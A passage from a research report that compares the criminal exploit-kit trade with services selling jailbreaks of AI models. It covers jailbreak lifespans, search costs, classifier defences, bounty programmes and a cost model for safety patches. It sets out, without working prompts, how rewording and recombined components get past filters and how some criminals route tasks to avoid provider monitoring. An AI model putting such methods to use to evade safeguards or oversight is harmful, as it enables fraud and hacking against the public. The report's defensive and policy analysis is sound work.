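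Storm-2139 is the only case on that list aimed mainly at people who sold a way around an AI model's safety limits. A few others involved AI in other ways. RedVDS, for example, rented out virtual computers that criminals used alongside AI tools to commit fraud. The list comes from one company, so it is uncertain how often police elsewhere have arrested sellers of AI bypasses.

Microsoft says that its earlier legal action against Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam, reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%. The group had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them to other criminals. These accounts were mostly useful for email fraud and other crimes, not for access to AI models. A similar fall in the supply of fake AI accounts would make resellers pay more to replace each banned account.

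The defendants violated the first court order, and Microsoft obtained a second one in July 2024, according to its law firm, Cahill (2024). Microsoft later asked the US District Court for the Southern District of New York for a permanent ban on the defendants' activities and a default judgment, which a court can grant when defendants fail to respond.

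## How long a jailbreak lasts once the provider responds

A provider can change a hosted model for all users at once, so a jailbreak's value depends on how soon the provider responds and how soon someone finds a way around the fix.

"How long a jailbreak lasts" can mean three different things:

- The life of a prompt is the time until one exact wording stops working.
- The life of a method is the time until the provider can block the idea behind the prompt, however people word it.
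- The replacement time is how long an attacker needs to find another jailbreak after losing one.

A seller can tolerate prompts that soon stop working if the method behind them still works or a replacement takes little time or money to find. Researchers have measured fairly well how many hours and dollars it takes to find a new jailbreak. The evidence on how long prompts and methods last is mostly indirect and largely from 2023.

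### Prompts that circulated for months

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt websites and public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They sorted the 1,405 jailbreaks among them into 131 families of similarly worded prompts. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts and circulated for 42 days on average. The 11 larger families circulated for 208 days on average.

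These figures measure how long people kept posting similar prompts, not how long the prompts worked. Some families were still spreading when the data ended. One large family first appeared in August 2023 and last appeared on 17 December, so its 123 days are a minimum. Other prompts first circulated privately on Discord, where users trying to avoid detection asked one another not to post them publicly. One family took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit.

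To test whether the prompts worked, the researchers tried five from each large family on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. They combined each prompt with 390 questions on topics that OpenAI's rules restricted, and asked each question five times. The table shows how often the model answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
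| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The first column is high because the questions covered subjects such as legal advice and political lobbying, which the model often discussed without a jailbreak. On illegal activity, the March version answered 5% of questions without a jailbreak and 52% with one.

Prompts that were already public in early March kept working for at least three and a half months, and most had failed within about eight months. The versions are too far apart to date the change more precisely.

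By November, using an old jailbreak prompt was less effective than using none. The model refused even to add one and one when the request included an old jailbreak prompt. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard, which seems to have detected the jailbreak prompts rather than the harmful questions.

Such a safeguard is weak against rewording. Small automatic changes to the text raised the average success rate from 10% to as much as 39%, and the best prompt's rate from 48% to 86%. Beating a prompt's previous score took fewer than ten attempts on average. OpenAI had stopped most of the original prompts, but the methods behind them kept more than half of their earlier success rate.

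### Methods changed slowly in 2023

A detector that learns from old jailbreaks will catch new ones only if they use similar methods. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and did not update it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% at first to 5.5% nine months later. It still caught the large majority, so most later jailbreaks must have resembled the early ones.

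Retraining the detector every week on its own judgements, with no new human labels, kept the share of jailbreaks it missed at about 0.3%. The detector wrongly flagged one ordinary request in a thousand.

The study may make methods look more stable than they are. The researchers assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector. They also chose many of the prompts by votes on a jailbreak website, where an old favourite could stay near the top for months. And attackers had little reason to invent new methods while the old prompts still worked, as most did until at least June.

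A provider can also break a jailbreak by accident when it releases a new model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared 3,212 prompts across related models. Only 4.7% worked at least nine times in ten on every model, while 6.7% almost never worked on any. Results for the rest varied between models or between attempts.

Reliable jailbreaks carried over least well to models with a different base model, the general model that a developer trains to follow instructions and refuse some of them. Each new generation of models should therefore break some of the sellers' prompts, even ones the provider has never seen. A service like Kriminal, which can switch to another company's model, may also need new prompts when it does.

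### Amateurs against GPT-3.5

In 2023, almost anyone could find a new jailbreak after a provider blocked an old one. For *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), Yu, Liu and colleagues asked 92 people to make GPT-3.5 write a believable fake news story. Half rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at five out of ten or lower. Participants could try as often as they liked, and each received a $15 gift card.

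Many of the novices succeeded, although some failed every time and the self-described experts did better. Half of each group could ask ChatGPT for help with their prompts, but this made no statistically significant difference.

The researchers then wrote a program that used AI to rework failed prompts, and it turned 729 of 766 (95%) into working jailbreaks within 100 rounds each. Losing a prompt would have been a minor inconvenience to anyone with such a program. But the test used GPT-3.5, a very old model, and asked for a fake news story, which is a fairly mild request.

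### Filters that made the search harder

Anthropic later made replacement jailbreaks much harder to find for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence that uses two smaller AI models as filters. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the main model writes it. Anthropic trains both on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. When a new threat appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples.

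The original system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried to make it both cheaper and stronger. They compared four designs:

- The previous generation judged requests and answers separately.
- The exchange classifier judged each answer together with the request, which made disguised content easier to recognise.
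- The two-stage system screened everything with a cheap classifier and sent suspicious exchanges to a better one.
- The production system replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity that costs almost nothing to run.

Anthropic offered rewards to red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, for finding a single technique that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues called a jailbreak "high-risk" if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. They also counted the jailbreaks that got answers to all eight.

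| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Answered all eight | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

The figure of zero for the two-stage system covers only the reward programme. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole range of harmful requests, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

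The production system refused 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial, so its low cost did not come from refusing more users. The improvement in security is less certain. If the system had been as weak as the previous generation, red-teamers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the questions and the reward rules between some of the tests.

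The one successful attack on the production system took 30 hours to find, but all the red-teamers together spent about 1,736 hours. A seller who hired people to search for a jailbreak would also have to pay those who found nothing. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the search would cost about $35,000, roughly 19 times what all of Kriminal's claimed messages would have brought in.

Some jailbreaks also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of the kind that had beaten the previous generation, and Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. A jailbreak can therefore keep working but be worth less to customers because the model's answers are worse.

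### Expert hours and search costs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has examined, but its experts now need much longer to find them in some systems. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds a 40-fold increase in the time needed to get help with biological misuse. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

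The increase doesn't apply to every model or every kind of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's tests, the speaker says jailbreaks for some requests still took only about ten minutes because companies had concentrated on protecting against a few kinds of misuse. The latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while those from other providers took about five hours.

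Hacking is more relevant to most criminal customers than biological weapons. AISI's team recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The team members are specialists with their own software, so a typical forum seller might take longer or fail. But a seller needs to succeed only once to supply many customers.

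In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. It broke known jailbreaks into their basic components, recombined these automatically and tried the results on four leading models. Finding a jailbreak that worked in every area tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 ($24 for hacking alone) and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would have to spend more than $14,000.

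Kriminal runs mainly on Grok, though apparently on older versions. Five of its cheapest monthly subscriptions would cover a $58 replacement jailbreak, so a patch to a model as weak against jailbreaks as Grok 4.5 would hardly affect such a seller's costs. If a replacement cost $14,000, the seller would need more than 1,000 subscriptions to pay for it.

FAR.AI warns that these are search costs, not market prices. The figures exclude the work of building the tools, though a skilled attacker might pay less. According to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, the test used about 1,500 combined attacks and excluded any that adapt after each refusal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that somebody has found a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6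 Sol.

FAR.AI's results are also some of the best recent evidence on how long jailbreak methods keep working. Some of the successful jailbreaks used components that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes, and every weakness belonged to a known type with an existing defence. A method that has stopped working on one company's model can therefore keep working on another's until the second company adopts the defence.

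### Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected cybersecurity partners.

The first claim of a jailbreak came a day later. A user called "d4rm3an" announced on the forum ReHub that he had extracted Fable 5's standing instructions and bypassed its limits on security topics, according to ZeroFox's *Flash Report*. He shared a demonstration and what he said was the complete jailbreak. ZeroFox reported the claim without testing it. Even if he had the instructions, he would also have had to get past Fable 5's classifiers, which are a separate defence.

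Researchers at Amazon had stronger evidence. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that thousands of hours of testing before release had found no universal one. It later reported that every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, the jailbreak worked but gave users only what they could already get from other models, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

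According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted too. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

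The public could have used the Amazon technique for three days at most before the shutdown, and Anthropic had a fix within 18 days of the government's order. Neither figure is typical of jailbreaks, because companies rarely withdraw a whole model over one and few fixes can have been so urgent. The 99% figure applies only to the specific technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic gives no figure for new variations on it.

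Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It expects people to keep finding narrow ones, so it monitors use and keeps customers' data for 30 days to study attacks. A seller could therefore lose an account while the jailbreak still works, and would have to replace the account as resellers do.

### Rewards, and the missing repair times

A provider can't deliberately fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about, and most providers make jailbreaks hard to report. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with specific ways to report them. Both offer bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement.

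Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 is open to anyone and requires no such agreement, but it doesn't pay. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with screenshots of the dangerous answers, and received only an automatic reply.

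Other programmes offer larger sums. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in total prize money for people who jailbreak leading companies' models. OpenAI's bug bounty programme now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, but that maximum is not a standard price for a jailbreak.

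Someone who finds a hacking-related jailbreak for Fable 5 can report it without payment, save it for a contest or try to sell it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to Anthropic's own warning that a lack of well-paid reporting channels could push people towards the black market. They want an independent organisation to accept reports, pay rewards and publish how long each developer takes to fix the problems.

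The main gap in the evidence is how long those repairs take. Unlike the software flaws that Allodi studied, jailbreaks have no public record of disclosure dates. The agreement for Anthropic's weapons bounty also bars participants from discussing jailbreaks without the company's permission, even ones it has already fixed.

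## Where the two kinds of market match and differ

Research on the AI trade has other gaps besides repair times. The table compares the eight cases. "Measured" means researchers collected data by a stated method, even from a small sample. "Anecdotal" means the result is based on adverts, one person's account or a single incident.

| | Blackhole | Angler and Neutrino | Exploits by age | Booters | Chatbots of 2023 | Jailbreak services of 2026 | Stolen AI accounts | Jailbreaks after a fix |
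|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Anecdotal: $500 a month | Anecdotal: Neutrino rose to $7,000 a month | Measured: median $3,000 if sold separately | Anecdotal: $10 to $20 a month | Measured: mostly $65 to $120 a month | Anecdotal: $8 to $100 a month | Anecdotal: up to 97% off | Unknown |
| Decay | Anecdotal: old exploits nearly useless by 2015 | Anecdotal: faster patching shortened useful life | Measured: price falls about 20% when age doubles | Unknown | Measured: three of nine products ended with their models | Unknown | Unknown | Measured: success fell from 67% to 10% within five months |
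| Concentration | Measured: 29% of malicious addresses | Measured: Angler had up to 82% of kit activity | Measured: 22 sellers on one forum | Measured: one site had about 60% after the 2018 seizures | Measured: OpenAI behind six of seven traced products | Anecdotal: no dominant seller | Unknown | Unknown |
| Takedowns | Measured: attacks almost stopped within two weeks | Measured: kit traffic fell 96%, mostly before police announced arrests | Anecdotal: forum restricted entry after an arrest | Measured: at most 20% to 40% fewer attacks for six weeks | Anecdotal: WormGPT closed and others reused its name | Unknown | Anecdotal: cancelling keys did more than a lawsuit | Unknown |

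Nine of the 16 results for exploit kits are measured, compared with four of the 16 for AI jailbreaks. Those four all describe 2023, when the models and sellers were different, and none concerns a takedown. Some apparent differences between the two markets may therefore be due only to missing measurements.

### Paying for upkeep

Sellers in both markets learned to charge for upkeep. Kit authors moved from one-off licences to rentals that included new exploits. Allodi notes that kit sellers also disguised old exploits so that antivirus programs would miss them, and supplied customers with web visitors whose systems were vulnerable. Eight of the 14 paid chatbots from 2023 charged by the month. Lin and colleagues suggest that a low monthly price attracts more customers and keeps them loyal.

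EvilTokens, a phishing service that steals access to Microsoft accounts, may be the closest AI equivalent of a rented exploit kit. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), the service uses AI to search victims' email for payment details and to write fraudulent messages in their style. The jailbreak is built into the platform, so customers never see it, just as renters of the Blackhole exploit kit never had to handle an exploit.

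Sellers in both markets do little original research. Hughes and colleagues argue that the criminal underground rarely produces new kinds of exploit because it lacks the money and skills to develop them. Criminals are better at adapting what universities, companies and governments have invented. Most exploits in kits used flaws that others had already made public, and most AI sellers rent or download models that others built.

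Customers sometimes pay for mediocre work. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026), a study of sellers who hide malware from antivirus software, cites research on a service that disguised malicious Android apps. The service did a mediocre job but earned an estimated $5,100 to $61,160 in six months.

### Expensive specialists and borrowed names

Both markets sell cheap and expensive products. The Cool exploit kit cost 20 times as much as Blackhole, and Rapid7 sees a similar split between mass-market AI tools and specialist systems. But buyers of the expensive products seem to pay for different things. Cool's customers paid to get exploits early, while Rapid7 says the value at the top of the AI market lies in the choice of model, a reliable operator and connections to other criminal tools. There is no well-documented case of a seller charging thousands of dollars for early access to a jailbreak.

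Weak sellers copy strong ones in both markets, but exploit kit authors mainly copied code. Six of the ten leaked kits that Allodi and colleagues tested gave identical results. AI sellers have less code worth copying, so they use a famous name instead, and many products are called WormGPT. EscapeGPT's seller instead advertised his product as cheaper and better than WormGPT.

Adverts can also outlast the products they promote. Of the 25 adverts that Lin and colleagues had found, 24 were still online in March 2024, but only four of the nine products they had obtained still worked.

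### A fix that reaches everyone

The two markets differ most clearly in how a fix spreads. Exploit kits lost potential victims gradually, as people patched their computers, while the provider of a hosted model can fix it for all users at once.

The same jailbreak may still work on other companies' models. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that, according to the security company Mindgard, a prompt that had worked on ChatGPT also worked on Grok. Grok's owner would have to block the prompt separately, because OpenAI has no control over Grok.

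Jailbreak services may also have fewer methods to fall back on when one is blocked. The six exploit kits in Allodi's sample contained between two and 11 exploits, with a median of seven. If seven exploits each produced the same number of infections, patching one would eventually reduce infections by a seventh. Kriminal adds a single block of instructions to every request, according to ThreatDown. If xAI made Grok resist those instructions, most of the service would stop giving forbidden answers until the operators found a replacement.

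### The cost of a replacement

Replacing a jailbreak is cheap when the model is weakly protected. FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for $58, while an associate of Blackhole's author announced a budget of $100,000 for browser flaws. The first figure covers only one automated search with existing tools, and the second could have paid for several flaws, so the real gap is smaller than the difference between these figures, though probably still large.

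The gap is much narrower for the best-protected models. FAR.AI estimated that jailbreaking Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost more than $14,000. AI is also making software flaws cheaper to find. Check Point Research reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for about $20,000 in computing costs. On one set of Firefox tests, Mythos produced 181 successful exploits, compared with two for the earlier model Opus 4.6.

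Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, but a researcher used an ordinary Claude subscription to find a 13-year-old flaw in ActiveMQ, a widely used server program. If people keep finding flaws this way, a browser exploit could become cheaper to find than a jailbreak for a well-defended model.

### Models that nobody can recall

Buyers of jailbreaks can instead use uncensored models, which no provider can patch. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 11,598 of them on Hugging Face. About three quarters were compressed versions of other models, made to run on cheaper hardware, so buyers have fewer distinct models to choose from.

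Exploit kits had no real equivalent of the downloadable uncensored model. Criminals could use Blackhole's leaked code for free, but its exploits failed on newer computers. An uncensored model still gives the same answers years later, although they may be poor compared with those of newer models. That disadvantage may be shrinking, since *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (Axios, 2026) reports that downloadable models are approaching the hacking abilities of the leading commercial ones.

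Uncensored models also have many users outside cybercrime. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* traced 52 web applications to such models. Thirty-seven offered sexual role-play, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Developers would therefore probably keep publishing uncensored models even if police shut down every criminal chatbot.

### Who can see the attack

Adobe could not watch criminals attack Flash on other people's computers, so it depended on victims and security researchers to report attacks. But an AI provider receives every request to the models it hosts, so it can look for abuse and sometimes reconstruct a whole crime. In August 2025, Anthropic described how an extortionist had used its programming assistant, Claude Code, to break into networks, steal data and write ransom demands.

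A provider that can see the requests may still not notice misuse in time. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one attacker used Claude Code to help break into nine Mexican government agencies. According to Check Point Research, researchers who examined materials on servers the attacker controlled found 1,088 prompts, which had led the AI to run 5,317 commands.

Provider monitoring or the attackers' own mistakes exposed all the operations in Check Point's report, and none of the victims' security systems detected them. A careful criminal who runs a model on his own hardware avoids the provider's monitoring, so known cases probably overstate the share of AI crime that uses commercial models.

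Some criminals choose their models with monitoring in mind. EvilTokens used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for translation, which looks harmless, but wrote its fraudulent emails with an open Llama model hosted by the company Groq. Check Point thinks the operators wanted to keep the riskiest work away from OpenAI's closer monitoring. They still depended on Groq, which could have cut them off.

### Few sellers or few back ends

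The exploit kit trade had clear leaders, as the figures for Blackhole and Angler show. In the AI trade, one seller posted 11 of the 25 adverts from 2023, or 44%. Adverts cost very little and don't measure sales, so this is weak evidence that the seller had a larger market share than Blackhole. There is much stronger evidence that the AI products relied on a small number of back ends. OpenAI supplied the models for nearly all the paid products that researchers could trace, and GPT-3.5 alone ran 88% of the free ones.

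The kit trade also depended on a few companies' software. About 95% of the exploits Angler served in July 2015 attacked Flash or Internet Explorer. Adobe and Microsoft could not remove these programs from everyone's computers at once, and Flash remained a target for years. By contrast, OpenAI retired two models on a single day, and three criminal products stopped working.

The AI trade may no longer depend on so few back ends. The services researchers examined in 2026 used models from several developers, and many sellers have alternatives ready. Of the 52 web applications in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, 79% offered more than one model. Trim's guide recommended three other models for requests that Claude refused, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*.

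Concentration helps defenders only if the supplier can still cut off access. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen2 model types account for at least 39% of the uncensored models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. But the companies that created these types cannot withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

Pressure therefore has to match the product:

- Arresting the author can end an exploit kit, because customers depend on that person for new exploits.
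- Arresting the seller of a simple jailbreak service may achieve less, because another seller can rent the same model the next day. The model's provider can do more by patching it and closing the seller's accounts.
- Resellers such as OpenRouter can make it harder to switch models after a ban.
- Hosting sites can remove uncensored models, but this would come late. Hugging Face acts only when users report a model, and a third of those in the study had already spread to five other platforms.

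### Does the comparison mislead?

Criminals can use AI without buying a jailbreak, whereas drive-by infections could not work without exploits. This difference is the best reason to doubt the comparison, because it suggests that jailbreak services play only a minor role in criminal use of AI. Hughes and colleagues found that most criminals who adopted AI used mainstream products. Discussion of WormGPT never exceeded 25 threads at a time, and beginners got more use from ready-made scripts than from AI coding tools. The attacker in the Mexican case got around Claude's refusals, and there is no sign that they bought a jailbreak service to do it.

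Much of the remaining demand went to free products. According to Lin and colleagues, malicious chatbots on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots. Free exploit kits were usually old leaked copies, so a criminal who wanted recent exploits normally had to pay.

The products also do different things. A successful exploit gives the customer control of a computer, which he can use or sell. A jailbroken model gives him text or code, whose value depends on what he can do with it. Prices of $13 a month for a chatbot and $500 a month for Blackhole are therefore a poor guide to which did more harm.

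Direct comparisons with exploit kits are hard to find in published work. In an interview with CyberScoop, Andy Piazza of Unit 42 instead likened malicious AI to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two legitimate security-testing programs that criminals also use. Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike are a good parallel for uncensored models because the original developers control neither. The comparison fits hosted models less well because the provider can change the model or close an account at any time.

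These objections rule out using exploit kits to estimate how much crime AI causes or how large the jailbreak trade might become. They are weaker against a narrower comparison of sellers whose products depend on a weakness that another company can fix. Whether that weakness is in Flash or Grok, the sellers have to find new ones, decide who pays for them, and keep customers through interruptions. EvilTokens also shows that a jailbreak can be a working part of a larger criminal service, even if few people buy jailbreaks separately.

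Hughes and colleagues partly support this narrower comparison, although they are sceptical about criminal AI. Their early results suggest that AI is intensifying cybercrime-as-a-service, the sale of criminal services, without overturning it. They also found encouraging signs that safety limits are preventing some new kinds of harm from growing. Those limits would make little difference if most criminals could easily do without the answers they block.

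## What a model-level safety patch is worth

A model-level safety patch prevents crime only while buyers cannot get the same help elsewhere. Its value therefore depends on how soon somebody finds another jailbreak and how many buyers can switch to a different model in the meantime. The simple mathematical model below, which is this report's own, combines these quantities. Most of its numbers are illustrative.

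### When a jailbreak pays for itself

A jailbreak earns a seller more than it costs if:

*r* × *L* > *c*

Here *r* is the daily income that depends on the jailbreak, *L* is the number of days it works, and *c* is the cost of finding it.

Lin and colleagues attributed about $28,000 in revenue to WormGPT over two months, or about $460 a day. At that rate, a jailbreak that the provider fixes after three days earns about $1,400, and a seller who spent more than that finding it loses money. The corrected total of about $10,300 works out to only $170 a day, or about $500 in three days. WormGPT ran on a downloadable model and did not rely on a jailbreak that a provider could fix, so these figures are only a rough guide to what a well-known seller might earn.

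Dividing *c* by *r* gives the time a jailbreak must last to pay for itself. The table uses FAR.AI's estimates of search costs and includes an income of $50 a day, which is what Kriminal would earn if 115 customers bought its cheapest plan.

| Daily income | Grok 4.5 ($58) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (at most $300) | Claude Fable 5 (at least $14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1.2 days | 6 days | 280 days |
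| $170 | 8 hours | 1.8 days | 82 days |
| $460 | 3 hours | 16 hours | 30 days |

The provider's patching speed matters most in the middle column. To make Grok jailbreaks unprofitable for a seller who earns $170 a day, xAI would have to fix each one within eight hours. The same seller would need a Fable 5 jailbreak to last almost three months to break even, so even a slow fix would cause a loss.

Real sellers may have more time than the table allows, because subscribers pay in advance and may put up with a short interruption. But sellers also pay for hosting and model access, which the calculation leaves out.

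### What a fix prevents

For the provider, the value of a fix is the harm it prevents:

harm prevented = *h* × *D* × (1 − *s*)

Here *h* is the daily harm done through the jailbreak, *D* is the number of days until buyers have a replacement, and *s* is the share of buyers who immediately switch to an equally good substitute, such as an uncensored model.

Suppose a replacement takes ten days. If 90% of buyers switch (*s* = 0.9), the fix prevents one day of harm. If only 30% switch (*s* = 0.3), it prevents seven days of harm.

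Many substitutes are less effective than the original. If a substitute lets buyers do only a fraction *q* of the harm, the last term becomes (1 − *s* × *q*). With *s* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5, the same fix prevents 5.5 days of harm instead of one.

Only *c* has good recent measurements. The ten-day figure and both values of *s* are guesses, and nobody has measured *h*. The estimate of income (*r*) comes from a few doubtful cases, and there are hardly any figures for *L*.

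*D* could be much shorter than ten days. AISI's experts needed about six hours to get hacking tips from a new ChatGPT model. If sellers could replace a jailbreak that quickly, a fix would prevent only about four hours of harm at *s* = 0.3.

There is some indirect evidence about *s*. Hughes and colleagues found a preference for mainstream products, which suggests that many buyers might be slow to switch. But sellers such as Kriminal can switch on their customers' behalf, which would raise *s*.

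### Five predictions

The price of a single prompt should fall to almost nothing, at least for weakly protected models, because anyone can copy it and buyers can't tell whether it will work next week. Trim's free guide to jailbreaking Claude fits this prediction. Regular, confirmed sales of single Grok prompts for hundreds of dollars would refute it. A jailbreak for a model like Fable 5 could still be expensive, but the seller would have to keep it secret and offer it to only a few customers, as Paunch did with the exploits in Cool.

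Sellers will probably charge for replacements instead. If a provider patches a jailbreak every three days, a service needs ten new ones a month. At $58 each, the total would be $580, which Kriminal could cover from an income of $1,500. At $300 each, it would be $3,000, and Kriminal would have to raise its prices or close. The prediction would be wrong if customers kept paying for services that did not repair broken jailbreaks, or if most sellers went back to one-off sales.

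Exploit kit sellers were under less pressure to add new exploits because their old ones still worked on unpatched computers. Allodi found that new exploits reached the market much more slowly than researchers often assumed.

Fixing jailbreaks quickly should push sellers towards uncensored models. At the price in Trim's guide, a server for an uncensored model costs about $2,160 a month, or $72 a day. The server is cheaper once a seller spends more than that on replacement jailbreaks. A seller should therefore switch if $300 jailbreaks last less than about four days, or if $58 jailbreaks last less than about 19 hours.

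This comparison leaves out differences in quality and the fees for using a commercial model. Researchers could test the prediction by identifying the back ends of the same services before and after a provider speeds up its fixes. The prediction would be wrong if the services kept the same back ends or only switched to other commercial models.

A defence against a whole class of jailbreaks should prevent far more harm than a fix for one prompt. A fix that sellers can get around within an hour by rewording the prompt prevents at most an hour's harm, while a broader defence that takes them 30 days to beat prevents 21 days' harm at *s* = 0.3. The large differences in FAR.AI's search costs suggest that broad defences can make the search much harder. This prediction would be wrong if attackers regularly beat new broad defences as cheaply as they reword old prompts.

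OpenAI made one fairly broad repair in about a week, before it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, tested the model with its separate biology filters switched off (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The first version refused only 2.1% of requests for help with evading the safety checks on DNA orders. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. With the filters still off, the updated model refused every such request.

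The filters in the planned public versions had blocked all these requests anyway. SecureBio still thinks it's important for the model itself to refuse, because a jailbreak could get past the filters and OpenAI could switch them off for trusted customers. The second test used the same requests, so it doesn't show how well the repair would work against someone trying to get around it.

Finally, patches should reduce crime most when they block abilities that open-weight models, which anyone can download, do not yet have. This prediction would be wrong if patches reduced crime just as much when an open-weight model offered the same help. That could happen if criminals kept using commercial models out of habit or because those models were easier to use.

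### How far behind open-weight models are

In December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind public proprietary models in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each model's lag from the first day a public proprietary model had reached its score on a combined index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, but the gap grows every day until a better open-weight model appears.

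The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. One likely reason is that public questions, or similar ones, end up in the training data.

Recent estimates put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) puts the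 gap for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months.

A few months can make a large practical difference. In July, the UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, asked an earlier Kimi model, Kimi K3, to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

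The simulated network attack had 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models finished it six and seven times.

These results can stand in for *q*, the fraction of harm that a substitute allows. If only finished attacks do harm, Kimi K3 allows about 15% as much as the best closed models. With *D* = 10 and *s* = 0.9, a fix would then prevent nearly nine days' harm instead of one. That estimate is probably too high, because a half-finished attack can still expose data and the simulated network had no defenders. The testers also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the results show what a customer could do with a fully successful jailbreak.

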